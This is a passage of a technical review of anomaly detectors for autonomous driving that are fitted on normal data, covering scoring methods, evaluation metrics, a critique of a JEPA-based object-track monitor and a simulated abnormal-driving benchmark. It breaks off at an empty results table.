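# Anomaly detectors fitted on normal driving data and tested on unseen behaviour in autonomous vehicles

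## How a detector is fitted on normal driving and scored

Anomaly detection finds observations that do not fit a pattern learned from ordinary ones. In an autonomous vehicle, monitoring software runs alongside the driving system and flags a road user or a whole scene that looks unlike the everyday driving data it learned from. Engineers can then study the flagged recording or add it to the training data. The international standard ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise without any component breaking. It prescribes monitoring once customers are driving the vehicle on public roads, as Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues explain in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026).

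Many of these monitors are trained only on normal data, meaning driving data that their developers assume to show ordinary behaviour, with no examples of the anomalies they should detect. An anomaly here is whatever the monitor is meant to flag in a given experiment, which varies between experiments.

### Why labelled anomalies are scarce

Training a classifier to tell normal driving from anomalies would require examples of both, and anomalies are hard to collect. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) mentions a trailer carrying a tree, a stop sign printed on a billboard and a zoo breakout. A single driver may never encounter any of these, but a large fleet running the same software will encounter such oddities fairly often. Many would be dangerous or infeasible to record on purpose, so Bogdoll created them in a simulator.

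Finding anomalies in existing recordings is also slow. Le, Manhardt and colleagues judged manual labelling impractical for their 100 hours of test drives, which came to about 3.6 million frames at roughly ten frames a second (*Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, 2025). Fertig and colleagues knew of no public driving dataset with anomalies labelled for individual tracked road users.

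Even a good collection of labelled anomalies would be incomplete, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly. A classifier trained to recognise trailers carrying trees, for example, learns little about billboards. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) make this point in general terms in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, but they also note that including a few true anomalies in training can improve detection considerably. The case for using normal data alone is therefore mostly practical.

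The literature often calls this approach "unsupervised", which can mislead. Bogdoll points out that the word often means the detector was trained only on normal data, which somebody had to identify as normal. If that data includes a few unnoticed anomalies, the detector will treat them as ordinary driving.

### From sensor readings to an embedding

A vehicle's perception system turns camera, radar or lidar (laser ranging) data into an object list, which records each tracked road user's position, speed and heading over time. A car tracked for ten seconds at two readings a second gives 20 readings of four numbers each (two for position, one for speed, one for heading), or 80 numbers. A pedestrian tracked for four seconds at the same rate gives 32.

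Comparing such records directly works poorly. They differ in length, and differences in position, measured in metres, can outweigh differences in heading, measured in radians. Two cars making the same left turn at different junctions also have different coordinates. An encoder therefore turns each record into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers intended to be similar for similar driving.

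Training an encoder without labels requires a task that can be built from the data alone. Fertig and colleagues hide a few time steps of each track and train a network to predict the embedding of the hidden steps from the visible ones. They then keep the encoder and take the maximum of each embedding dimension over time, which gives 32 numbers for a track of any length. The same idea works for camera images, where developers can skip the training. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses image encoders that other groups had already trained on very large picture collections.

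### The protocol

With an encoder to hand, the usual experiment runs as follows.

1. Train the encoder without labels, or take a pre-trained one, and freeze it.
2. Pass the normal data through it and store the embeddings.
3. Fit a detector, which is any method that takes an embedding and returns an anomaly score, on the stored embeddings.
4. Choose a threshold above which a score counts as a flag.
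5. Score a test set that mixes unseen normal cases with anomalies, and count the false alarms (normal cases flagged) and misses (anomalies not flagged).

In the pure form of the protocol, anomalies are used only in the last step. The standard way to set the threshold without them is to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α and place the threshold so that a share α of the normal scores lies above it. That rate may not hold on the road. Keser and colleagues instead set their threshold with a few normal and a few anomalous samples, so their method requires some anomalies in advance.

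The simplest detector compares a new embedding z with every stored normal embedding z₁, …, zₙ and keeps the best match. With cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, the score is

s(z) = 1 − maxᵢ cos(z, zᵢ), where cos(z, zᵢ) = (z · zᵢ) / (‖z‖ ‖zᵢ‖).

In this example, five normal tracks, A to E, have two-dimensional embeddings. The detector scores each one by comparing it with the other four, because a track compared with itself would match perfectly. X and Y are new cases, both anomalies.

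| Case | Embedding | Nearest normal case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | B | 0.0050 |
| B | (10, 1) | C | 0.0048 |
| C | (10, 2) | B | 0.0048 |
| D | (10, 4) | C | 0.0167 |
| E | (5, 10) | D | 0.2526 |
| X (new) | (10, −5) | A | 0.1056 |
| Y (new) | (30, 3) | B | 0 |

The threshold is the 80% quantile of the normal scores, which is the fourth smallest of the five, 0.0167. X scores well above it, so the detector flags X. The detector misses Y because Y points in exactly the same direction as B and cosine similarity ignores length. With straight-line distance instead, the threshold would be 2 and Y would be about 20 units from its nearest neighbour, so the detector would flag it. Neither measure would detect an anomaly at (10, 3), between C and D.

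E is a normal but unusual case, and scoring it against the other stored embeddings would raise a false alarm. Because E is itself stored, the detector will pass any future case whose embedding points in the same direction. If E was really an unnoticed anomaly in the normal data, the detector will always miss anomalies whose embeddings point that way.

### Other detectors

Keser and colleagues use a score related to the nearest-neighbour score that needs less computation. They average the new embedding's cosine similarity to all normal embeddings, or compare the new embedding only with the mean of the normal ones, which takes a single comparison however large the dataset. But averaging hides the separation between groups in the normal data. If half of the normal embeddings point east and half point north, a new one pointing north-east has a higher average similarity to them than any of the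 normal ones does, although none of them points in that direction.

Local Outlier Factor (LOF) also uses neighbours, but it allows for the fact that some regions of ordinary driving are densely populated and others sparse. It first defines a slightly smoothed distance from a to a neighbour b,

reach(a, b) = max(distance from b to its own k-th neighbour, ‖a − b‖),

and takes the local density of a to be 1 divided by the average reach from a to its k nearest neighbours. The score is then

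LOF(a) = (average density of a's neighbours) / (density of a).

A value near 1 means that the data around point a is about as densely packed as the data around its neighbours. In the example, with k = 1 and straight-line distances, A, B and C score exactly 1, D scores 2 and E scores 3.9.

Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, because all points tend to end up roughly equally far apart. Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek proposed angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) in 2008 to get round this. Someone standing in the middle of a crowd sees people in every direction, while someone standing well outside sees them all in roughly the same direction. The method accordingly takes every pair of normal points, looks at the angle between them as seen from z, and computes how much that angle varies. Its outlier factor is the variance, over all pairs i and j, of

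(zᵢ − z) · (zⱼ − z) / (‖zᵢ − z‖² ‖zⱼ − z‖²),

where nearer pairs carry more weight. A low variance marks an outlier, so the sign has to be flipped to get an anomaly score. Because of the squared lengths in the denominator, distance still plays a part.

A different approach is to estimate how probable each region of the embedding space is under normal driving. A Gaussian mixture model describes the normal data as K overlapping bell-shaped clouds,

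p(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Cₖ),

where cloud k has weight πₖ, centre μₖ and covariance Cₖ, and the score is −log p(z). With a single cloud, this ranks cases by their distance from the mean, adjusted for the spread of the data in each direction. The choice of K matters: too few clouds paper over gaps between the groups, and too many start to fit accidents of the sample.

Normalizing flows drop the assumption of bell-shaped clouds. A flow is a neural network g that maps each embedding to a point of the same dimension and can be run backwards. Training adjusts g until the mapped normal data look like draws from one standard bell curve. The density then follows from the change-of-variables rule,

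p(z) = N(g(z); 0, I) · |det J(z)|,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of g, and the determinant accounts for how much g stretches or squeezes space around z. The score is again −log p(z). Flows are flexible, but Ruff and colleagues report that they often assign high likelihood to anomalies, seemingly because low-level detail dominates the calculation.

Estimating a whole density is arguably more than the job needs, since a monitor only has to know where normal driving ends. The one-class support vector machine goes straight for the boundary. It maps embeddings into a richer space through a function φ and looks for a flat surface that separates the normal data from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

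minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to w · φ(zᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The vector w sets the direction of the boundary, ρ sets its offset, and each ξᵢ allows one normal case to fall on the wrong side with a penalty. The score is ρ − w · φ(z), which is positive for cases outside the boundary. The setting ν caps the share of normal cases left outside, so it is a rough target for the false-alarm rate.

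Deep SVDD (short for support vector data description) uses a sphere in place of a flat surface, and it trains the encoder f and the detector together. In its simple form it pulls all normal cases towards a centre c by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖² + a regularisation term,

where xᵢ is the raw input, and it scores a new case by its squared distance from c. There is an obvious way to cheat. A network that sends every input to c achieves a perfect result and detects nothing, so developers have to rule that out, for example by restricting the network's architecture or adding a second training task.

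Isolation Forest needs neither distances nor densities. It picks a random feature and a random cut-off, splits the data, and repeats until every case sits alone. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after few splits. Le and colleagues give the score as

s(z) = 2^(−h(z)/c(m)), with c(m) = 2H(m − 1) − 2(m − 1)/m,

where h(z) is the average number of splits over many random trees, m is the number of cases used per tree, and H(i) is the i-th harmonic number, about ln(i) + 0.577. For m = 256, c(m) comes to about 10.2. A case that takes 10.2 splits on average therefore scores 0.5, and one that takes only four scores about 0.76.

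All of these detectors rely on an encoder that compresses its input, and if the compression removes the detail that makes a case anomalous, no later formula can recover it.

### Scores from reconstruction and prediction error

Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, sort detection methods for driving into five families, and in two of them the score comes from a network's mistakes. A reconstruction method compresses the input x with an encoder e, rebuilds it with a decoder d, and uses the error as the score:

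s(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖².

A network trained to reconstruct only normal data should reconstruct normal inputs well and other inputs badly. A prediction method forecasts what comes next and measures how far the forecast is from what happens. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) includes a component that does this for individual road users by predicting their future paths.

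Reconstruction and prediction errors are easy to interpret because an engineer can see which time step or image region produced them, whereas a distance between embeddings covers the whole track or image. But these errors are not quite a measure of how much an input differs from the normal data. A network can learn to reconstruct inputs so generally that it reconstructs anomalies well too. A large prediction error may also only mean that the moment was hard to predict, since even an ordinary pedestrian's position several seconds ahead is uncertain. Fertig and colleagues use a prediction task only to train the encoder, and they compute the anomaly score from where the embedding lies.

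### Measuring performance

A detector's error rates depend on its threshold, so researchers usually report at least one measure that covers all thresholds. The most common is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal cases flagged. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. *In or Out?* (2023), a paper on testing image classifiers, states that ties count as half by convention. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, but a detector can score below 0.5. In a comparison by Ruff and colleagues on photographs of screws, one SVDD model reached only 0.086 because it nearly always rated damaged screws as more normal than intact ones. A detector built on a generative network reached 0.996 on the same pictures.

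AUPR is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged cases that really are anomalies) against recall (the share of anomalies that are flagged). Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of anomalies in the test set, which is 0.5 if half the cases are anomalies and 0.01 if one in a hundred is. This makes AUPR hard to compare between experiments with different shares of anomalies. But it is more informative than AUROC when anomalies are rare, because AUROC can then overstate how well a detector works.

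Neither number measures how well the detector performs at a threshold an operator could use. If people must review every flag from a fleet of vehicles, only a low false-alarm rate is workable. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is the share of anomalies that score above a threshold exceeded by 1% of normal cases.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, has two meanings, depending on which class counts as positive. If anomalies are the positives, FPR95 is the share of normal cases the detector flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalies. If normal cases are the positives, it is the share of anomalies the detector accepts as normal when the threshold is high enough to accept 95% of normal cases. Lower is better under both definitions.

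The two versions of FPR95 can give very different values. Suppose there are 100 normal cases with scores spread evenly from 0.01 to 1.00, and 100 anomalies, of which 90 score 2 and ten score just above 0.50. Catching 95 anomalies requires lowering the threshold to about 0.50, which flags half of the normal cases, so the first FPR95 is 50%. Accepting 95 normal cases puts the threshold just above 0.95, which misses the ten low-scoring anomalies, so the second FPR95 is 10%. If instead the anomalies have the evenly spread scores, 90 normal cases score far below them, and ten normal cases score near the middle of the anomalies' range, the first FPR95 drops to 10% and the second rises to 50%. AUROC is 0.95 in both situations, but the detection rate at 1% false alarms falls from 90% to 50%.

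Authors do not always state which definition they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) describes studies that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without explanation, and *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) documents the same inconsistency. ("Out-of-distribution", or OOD, means data from a different probability distribution than the normal data.) The choice of definition also affects AUPR, which is why some papers report an "AUPR-in" and an "AUPR-out". It does not affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves AUROC unchanged.

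Treating normal cases as the positives has a long history in image recognition. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) did so, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. Driving research has inherited both this convention and the opposite one, which treats anomalies as the positives. Keser and colleagues count anomalies accepted as normal as false positives, while Fertig and colleagues count normal cases flagged as anomalies, so their FPR95 figures are not directly comparable.

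## A monitor for tracked objects tested on artificially altered speeds

A vehicle's path-planning software uses the object list, so an error in the list can lead to a bad driving decision even when the software works as designed. Fertig and colleagues built their monitor to catch such errors and tested whether it could find tracks in which they had falsified a single speed reading.

### Training the encoder

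The training method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 and other researchers have since applied to images and video. It uses three networks: a context encoder, a target encoder with the same structure, and a smaller predictor.

1. Hide four time steps of a track.
2. Pass the visible steps through the context encoder, which produces an embedding for each of them.
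3. Let the predictor estimate the embeddings of the hidden steps from those of the visible ones.
4. Compute the actual embeddings of the hidden steps with the target encoder, which in the standard JEPA design sees the whole track.
5. Adjust the context encoder and the predictor to bring the estimates closer to the actual embeddings.
6. Move the target encoder's weights slightly towards the context encoder's.

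The quantity to minimise is the sum, over the hidden steps t, of

D(ẑₜ, z̄ₜ),

where ẑₜ is the predictor's estimate, z̄ₜ is the target encoder's embedding and D measures the distance between them. The target encoder's weights θ̄ follow the context encoder's weights θ by the rule

θ̄ ← 0.99 θ̄ + 0.01 θ.

The shortest tracks in the experiment have eight time steps, so hiding four removes half of them, while a track that lasts a full 20-second scene loses only a tenth. To fill in the middle of a left turn, the networks have to learn how speed and heading usually change through a turn.

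The last few centimetres of a measured position are mostly noise, and training a network on raw values would push it to predict that noise. With embeddings as the target, the encoders can leave the noise out. This also has a drawback for anomaly detection. The neighbouring steps cannot predict a one-off glitch either, so training favours, to some extent, encoders that discard glitches too.

As with Deep SVDD, training could collapse to a useless solution that gives every step of every track the same embedding. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) describes the usual remedy, in which training never adjusts the target encoder directly and its weights are a slow moving average of the context encoder's. At a rate of 0.99, the contribution of the target encoder's old weights halves after about 69 updates.

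A constant embedding would still be a perfect solution under this rule, but training tends not to reach it. *LeJEPA* (2025) calls the arrangement a heuristic and replaces it with an extra term in the training objective that prevents collapse. *Rethinking JEPA* also drops the moving average and uses a target encoder that stays frozen throughout training. The encoder that Fertig and colleagues trained evidently did not collapse, since no detector could have done better than chance with identical embeddings.

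Taking the maximum over time turns the context encoder's output into a single embedding per track, and it works well for brief errors. Suppose one dimension is 0.2 at every step of a track except one, where a wrong reading raises it to 1.0. The maximum rises by 0.8 however long the track is, while an average would rise by 0.1 on a track of eight steps and by only 0.02 on one of 40. However, if the wrong reading lowers a dimension, the maximum will usually stay the same. The maximum also doesn't reflect how long anything lasted, so a driver who weaves gently for 20 seconds may change the embedding less than a single bad reading does.

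### The altered tracks

The tracks come from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 traffic scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and sampled twice a second. Fertig and colleagues ran the perception system *FocalFormer3D* (2023) on the raw recordings to obtain an object list. It finds objects in lidar data, and its developers paired it with a separate tracking algorithm. Tracks shorter than four seconds were unusable, which left 18,253 tracked objects for training and 3,841 for testing.

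The team had no labelled anomalies to test on, so they made their own. For each test object, they picked one time step and added an error to the speed at that step. They drew the error from a normal distribution with a mean of 5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, so nearly every error lies between 4.7 and 5.3 m/s. They left the position, heading and all other speed readings unchanged. The test set contains equal numbers of normal objects and altered copies.

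Because the altered tracks are copies of the originals, both halves of the test set contain the same mix of cars and pedestrians and the same track lengths. A detector therefore cannot do well by, say, flagging every long track, and any success must come from the altered reading. The design would also allow a count of how often a copy scores higher than its original, but the published results compare only the two groups as a whole.

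Adding 5 m/s to a speed reading makes it much stranger for some road users than for others. A parked car appears to move at 5 m/s for one reading, although its position does not change. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s appears to sprint at 6.4 m/s. When a car's reading jumps from 10 to 15 m/s, both speeds are ordinary and only the sudden change is odd. *trajdata* (2023), which presents software for handling many motion datasets, counts 17.5% of the road users in nuScenes as stationary. Fertig and colleagues do not break down their results by type of road user or original speed, so it is unclear how much of the detection rate comes from easy cases such as parked cars.

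### Detection rates

The team fitted three detectors on the embeddings: ABOD (the angle-based method), LOF with 15 neighbours, and a Gaussian mixture model with five components. As a baseline, they fitted the same three on the raw tracks. The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs of the encoder. The raw-track results have none because they don't use the encoder.

| Detector | Input | AUROC | False alarms when 95% of anomalies are caught | Anomalies caught at 5% false alarms | Anomalies caught at 1% false alarms |
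|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | Raw tracks | 0.521 | 93.9% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| ABOD | Raw tracks | 0.594 | 70.3% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Gaussian mixture | Raw tracks | 0.698 | 59.7% | 28.5% | 14.8% |
| LOF | Embeddings | 0.861 ± 0.03 | 62.6% ± 8 | 53.9% ± 8 | 27.1% ± 6 |
| ABOD | Embeddings | 0.877 ± 0.04 | 52.8% ± 13 | 52.9% ± 7 | 23.4% ± 2 |
| Gaussian mixture | Embeddings | 0.791 ± 0.04 | 69% ± 14 | 38.8% ± 4 | 11.4% ± 1 |

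ABOD on embeddings has the highest AUROC, while LOF does slightly better at the two low false-alarm rates. Both differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between training runs.

If each of the 3,841 test objects has one altered copy, ABOD at a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 38 normal objects and 900 altered ones. To catch 95% of the altered copies, it would also have to flag about 2,030 normal objects, more than half of them. Fertig and colleagues conclude that the monitor "remains functional" under a strict limit on false alarms. That seems fair if functional means catching some errors with few false alarms, although the monitor misses about three in four altered copies. In real use, errors would also affect far fewer than half of tracks, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of the flags.

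The standard deviations reflect only the randomness in training the encoder, not the uncertainty from using one particular set of test tracks. Even so, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection is unstable. For ABOD, the range within one standard deviation of the average is about 40% to 66%.

At a 1% false alarm rate, the strictest setting reported, the encoder's embeddings help only some detectors. They make a very large difference for LOF and ABOD, which both catch only 1% of anomalies on raw tracks, no better than guessing. The Gaussian mixture model catches fewer anomalies on embeddings (11.4%) than on raw tracks (14.8%), although its AUROC is higher on embeddings.

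Fertig and colleagues also varied the size of the error. They plotted LOF scores for normal objects and for copies with mean speed errors of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 m/s. The larger the error, the further the scores moved from those of the normal objects. This is some evidence that the detector was responding to the speed errors and not to an irrelevant feature of the tracks. But they gave no detection rates for the different sizes, so an engineer can't tell from this result how many errors of 2.5 m/s the monitor would catch.

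### Why the raw tracks are a weak baseline

Detectors of this kind look for sparse regions of the data, and which regions are sparse depends on how the data are expressed. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) explains the problem for particle physics, where researchers search for collisions that do not fit known processes. If y = f(z) is a reversible way of rewriting the data z, the probability density changes to

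p(y) = p(z) · |det(∂z/∂y)|.

Suppose cars' speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 20 m/s, so no speed is more unusual than any other. If an engineer records the square of the speed instead, the data for the same traffic bunch up near zero and thin out towards the top, so the fastest cars now lie in the sparsest region.

In raw coordinates, an altered track mostly looks ordinary, because its wrong speed is usually one that other road users reach. The encoder presumably produces coordinates in which a reading that conflicts with neighbouring readings stands out. The baseline is also somewhat unclear, since Fertig and colleagues say only that they converted the raw tracks into "a suitable format", and how they did so could matter a good deal.

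The comparison shows that raw tracks are a poor input for finding this kind of anomaly. But an engineer could define a better input by hand, so the comparison doesn't show that a trained encoder is needed.

### A simple plausibility check

Here is an example of a car travelling at a steady 8 m/s, with 5 m/s added to the third reading.

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Recorded speed (m/s) | Speed implied by positions (m/s) | Acceleration since last reading (m/s²) |
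|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 8 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 13 | 8 | +10 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8 | 8 | −10 |
| 2.0 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The readings are half a second apart, so the extra 5 m/s implies an acceleration of 10 m/s², slightly more than that of an object in free fall. An equal deceleration follows immediately, and most road users cannot change speed this way.

Rules to catch such readings already exist. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025), a field study of a driver-assistance feature, checks the quality of its GPS tracks by treating any acceleration outside the range from −8 to 5 m/s² as anomalous. An error of 5 m/s in the middle of a track could escape this rule only in the unusual case that the road user was braking at 5 m/s² or more just before the altered reading and speeding up at 2 m/s² or more just after it. The study also limits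 jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 15 m/s³ in either direction. The example exceeds this limit, with jerk reaching −40 m/s³.

Another option is to compare the recorded speed with the speed implied by the positions. Researchers who study false messages between connected vehicles have used this check for years, and *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) describes it as rudimentary but fast. *VeReMi* (2018), a dataset for comparing such methods, includes a version of the check that the developers tested at thresholds from 2.5 to 25 m/s. Fertig and colleagues changed the speed but not the positions, so every altered copy contains a mismatch of about 5 m/s in addition to any mismatch already there. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) builds plausibility checks into the perception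 system itself, combining them with the step that merges object lists from several sensors.

The most important gap in the experiment is that Fertig and colleagues report no baseline of this kind. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the encoder improves on a rule that takes a few lines of code. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) argues that simple rules can solve many test datasets in the wider field, a flaw it calls "triviality", and that much of the field's apparent progress may therefore be illusory.

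A plausibility check would raise false alarms too, because measured speeds are noisy. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports an average velocity error of about 0.3 m/s for a lidar detector that combines ten consecutive scans. If the errors in consecutive readings were independent, they would typically add less than 1 m/s² of spurious acceleration, which is harmless here. Rare large errors matter more. *trajdata* notes that accelerations calculated from such datasets probably include some overestimates, and a tracker that confuses two objects can produce a jump of any size.

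The comparison would be easy to run, since the dataset and the team's code are public. An engineer could use the largest acceleration in each track as its anomaly score and calculate the same measures as in the table of results. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the strictest setting, the outcome depends mainly on how many normal tracks contain a jump of around 10 m/s². If fewer than 1% do, the simple check would catch most of the altered copies, while ABOD on embeddings catches 23.4%. That seems the more likely result, but it is a guess without a count of those tracks.

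A trained encoder is more likely to be useful for detecting smaller errors. An error of 2.5 m/s implies accelerations of only 5 m/s² in either direction, which is at the edge of the permitted range or inside it. A rule on acceleration would miss many of these errors, though a rule on jerk might still find them. This makes the lack of detection rates in the severity test particularly unfortunate. At a higher sampling rate, errors would be easier to detect with simple rules. At the nuScenes lidar's 20 readings a second, a jump of 5 m/s between consecutive readings would imply an acceleration of 100 m/s².

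### Perception errors and road users' behaviour

The altered tracks imitate a fault in the vehicle's own perception. Fertig and colleagues describe the alterations as sporadic errors caused by, for example, the sensors or the tracking method. They also present the monitor as a way to detect unknown behaviour of objects, but the experiment offers little support for that. A car driving the wrong way down a street can have a smooth track in which speed, position and heading all agree. It is dangerous because of the direction of the lane, which an object list does not record. A driver who runs a red light is a similar case.

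The focus on perception errors fits the team's earlier work. In *Clustering and Anomaly Detection in Embedding Spaces*, Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch (2024) compared camera and laser scanner data on the same objects in nuScenes. They trained an encoder on the differences between the two and looked for anomalies among the embeddings. This allows engineers to find sensor errors without knowing an object's true position or speed, including errors that a check on a single track would miss, such as a distance that one sensor consistently overestimates. The method cannot find an error that both sensors make, and it needs two independent sensors, while the 2026 monitor needs only one object list. In an early poster on the project, *Intelligent Anomaly Recording*, Fertig and Botsch also give the goal as detecting anomalies in sensor data, and describe the sensor system as a frequent main cause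 of malfunctions.

A fixed jump in one reading is crude even as an imitation of perception errors. Fertig and colleagues modelled their alterations on *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023), which estimates the errors of a real perception system so that driving software can be tested in a simulator without simulating the sensors. Piazzoni and colleagues ran the open-source Apollo software on nuScenes and compared its output with the human annotations. They divided the vehicle's surroundings into sectors of 30 degrees and rings of 10 metres, with four levels of visibility for each zone. For every combination, they estimated how often Apollo detects an object, given whether it detected the object a moment earlier, and how far off the measured distance and direction are. The resulting errors depend on distance and on whether something blocks the view, and a missed object tends to stay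 missed for a while.

One of their simulated tests shows why lasting errors matter. A pedestrian stepped into the road ahead of the vehicle, and the team ran the scene 500 times for each set of sensors. The vehicle came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with errors typical of a camera alone, and in none with errors typical of lidar. The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar version, but it located the pedestrian so inaccurately that the driving software did not recognise the coming collision. The test by Fertig and colleagues includes no such lasting errors.

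Errors drawn from such a model could not simply replace the 5 m/s jump, though. The model reproduces the mistakes that a perception system usually makes, and tracks from the same system already contain them. A detector fitted on those tracks would treat these mistakes as normal, including the dangerous ones. A monitor that looks for unusual tracks can at best find errors that are unusual for the system being monitored.

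Altering one quantity at a time also makes the anomalies easier to find in one respect. Many trackers estimate position and speed together, so a real tracking error would often affect both. For example, both may change at once if a tracker jumps from one car to another. Changing only the speed makes it inconsistent with the position, which might not happen in a real error. The published results cover speed alone, so they do not show how well the monitor detects errors in position or heading.

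### Training tracks assumed to be normal

Nobody checked that the 18,253 training tracks were normal. There are two reasons to think that some were not.

First, the nuScenes team picked the dataset's 1,000 scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, choosing those they found interesting. Their criteria included rare objects, such as ambulances and animals, and potentially dangerous situations, such as jaywalkers and "incorrect behavior". The dataset therefore contains more odd behaviour than everyday traffic does, and a detector fitted on it will treat some of that behaviour as normal. This matters little for a test with falsified speeds, but it would matter a lot if the aim were to flag jaywalkers.

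Tracking errors are the other reason. In its developers' evaluation on the nuScenes test set, FocalFormer3D made 888 identity switches, cases in which the tracker mixes up which object is which. Some switches only split a track in two, but others attach part of one object's path to another's, which can produce the kind of sudden change that the monitor should flag.

Errors like these in the training data make the detector more tolerant of sudden changes. In the test data, a track with a real tracking error is counted as normal, so flagging it counts as a false alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold depends on the 38 highest-scoring normal objects, so a few dozen real errors among the 3,841 would be enough to raise it. The 23.4% may therefore understate the monitor's performance. The team could settle the question in an afternoon by checking the highest-scoring normal tracks by hand,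 which would also be a small trial of how it expects people to use the monitor.

### What happens after a flag

The monitor flags objects but does not intervene in the driving. Fertig and colleagues expect the vehicle to send flagged objects to the manufacturer for later analysis, which can also help engineers decide which recordings to label. *Intelligent Anomaly Recording (IAR)*, the project page of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, where Fertig and Botsch work, explains that the monitor runs in the vehicle because a fleet cannot record and evaluate everything, so the data must be filtered. The automotive supplier ZF Friedrichshafen funds the project.

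A detection rate of 23.4% looks better for this use than for a system that has to brake in time, since the monitor loses a recording when it misses an error and takes up some of an engineer's time when it raises a false alarm. Faults in a perception system also tend to recur. The monitor would have a 93% chance of catching a fault at least once in ten appearances if its chances of detecting it each time were independent, but they are unlikely to be. If the encoder discards whatever distinguishes a particular fault, the monitor will always miss that fault in every vehicle.

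The encoder and predictor together need about 13.7 million arithmetic operations per track. An average nuScenes frame contains 20 vehicles and seven pedestrians, so processing all of them twice a second would take about 740 million operations a second, a small load for a vehicle's computer. This figure excludes the detector. With 18,253 training objects, the full version of ABOD has to process about 167 million pairs for each new track. Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek also proposed a faster approximation that uses only the nearest neighbours, and a monitor in a vehicle would need that or something similar. LOF does not use pairs and performed about equally well.

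## Abnormal driving staged in a simulator

Testing whether a detector notices strange behaviour, and not only faulty readings, requires a road user who behaves strangely. *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) introduces R-U-MAAD (real-world urban settings for multi-agent anomaly detection), a benchmark for which a person drove one simulated car abnormally through recordings of real traffic.

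MAAD, the predecessor of R-U-MAAD, was entirely simulated. Human players drove two cars along a straight highway with a central divider, which produced 80 sequences of normal driving for training and 66 sequences for testing. R-U-MAAD kept the staged anomalies but took its normal data from Argoverse, a public dataset of road users' tracks recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh. This provided 205,942 training sequences, most about five seconds long. R-U-MAAD did not label these sequences and assumed that they showed normal driving.

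### How the team made the test set

1. Replay a recorded Argoverse scene, leaving out one car.
2. Put a simulated car in its place, with the same starting position and speed.
3. Let a person drive it with four keyboard commands: accelerate, brake, steer left and steer right. A model of the car turns these commands into a smooth path.
4. Record the car's position ten times a second.
5. Have annotators watch the scene from above and mark which intervals are normal and which are abnormal.

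The team recorded 80 abnormal drives and 80 normal ones. Both kinds were driven by keyboard, so a detector can't separate them just by recognising simulated motion. But a detector fitted on real tracks may score every test drive as slightly unusual, which could blur the difference between the two groups.

The annotators used 13 abnormal classes. The most common is ghost driving (driving against the traffic), with 202 time steps, followed by leaving the road (186) and obstructing a following car (179). Swerving to the right has only 26. Other classes include tailgating, abandoning a turn halfway and cutting across close to oncoming traffic. About 86% of the abnormal steps belong to classes that are abnormal only in relation to other cars or the road layout. The rest are staggering and swerving, which can be abnormal in themselves.

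Annotators also sorted normal driving into nine classes, so that researchers can see which ordinary manoeuvre a detector confuses with which anomaly. They marked transitions between normal and abnormal driving "ignore", and errors there don't count. Of 7,545 time steps, 1,412 are abnormal, 5,695 normal and 438 ignored.

### The eleven baselines

Each detector scores a time step using the 1.6 seconds of driving ending at that step. The two simplest need no training. One assumes the car keeps its initial velocity and measures how far the real path departs from that prediction. The other measures how far the real path departs from evenly spaced points on a straight line between the first and last positions.

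The other nine methods use three autoencoders, which compress a car's path into an embedding and reconstruct the path from it. The first takes only a single car's path as input, the second also takes the paths of neighbouring cars, and the third adds a detailed map. Wiederer and colleagues used each autoencoder to compute three anomaly scores. The first is the reconstruction error, the second comes from a one-class SVM fitted on the embeddings, and the third is the embedding's distance from the centre after the autoencoder is trained jointly with the Deep SVDD objective.

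| Method | What the model sees | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
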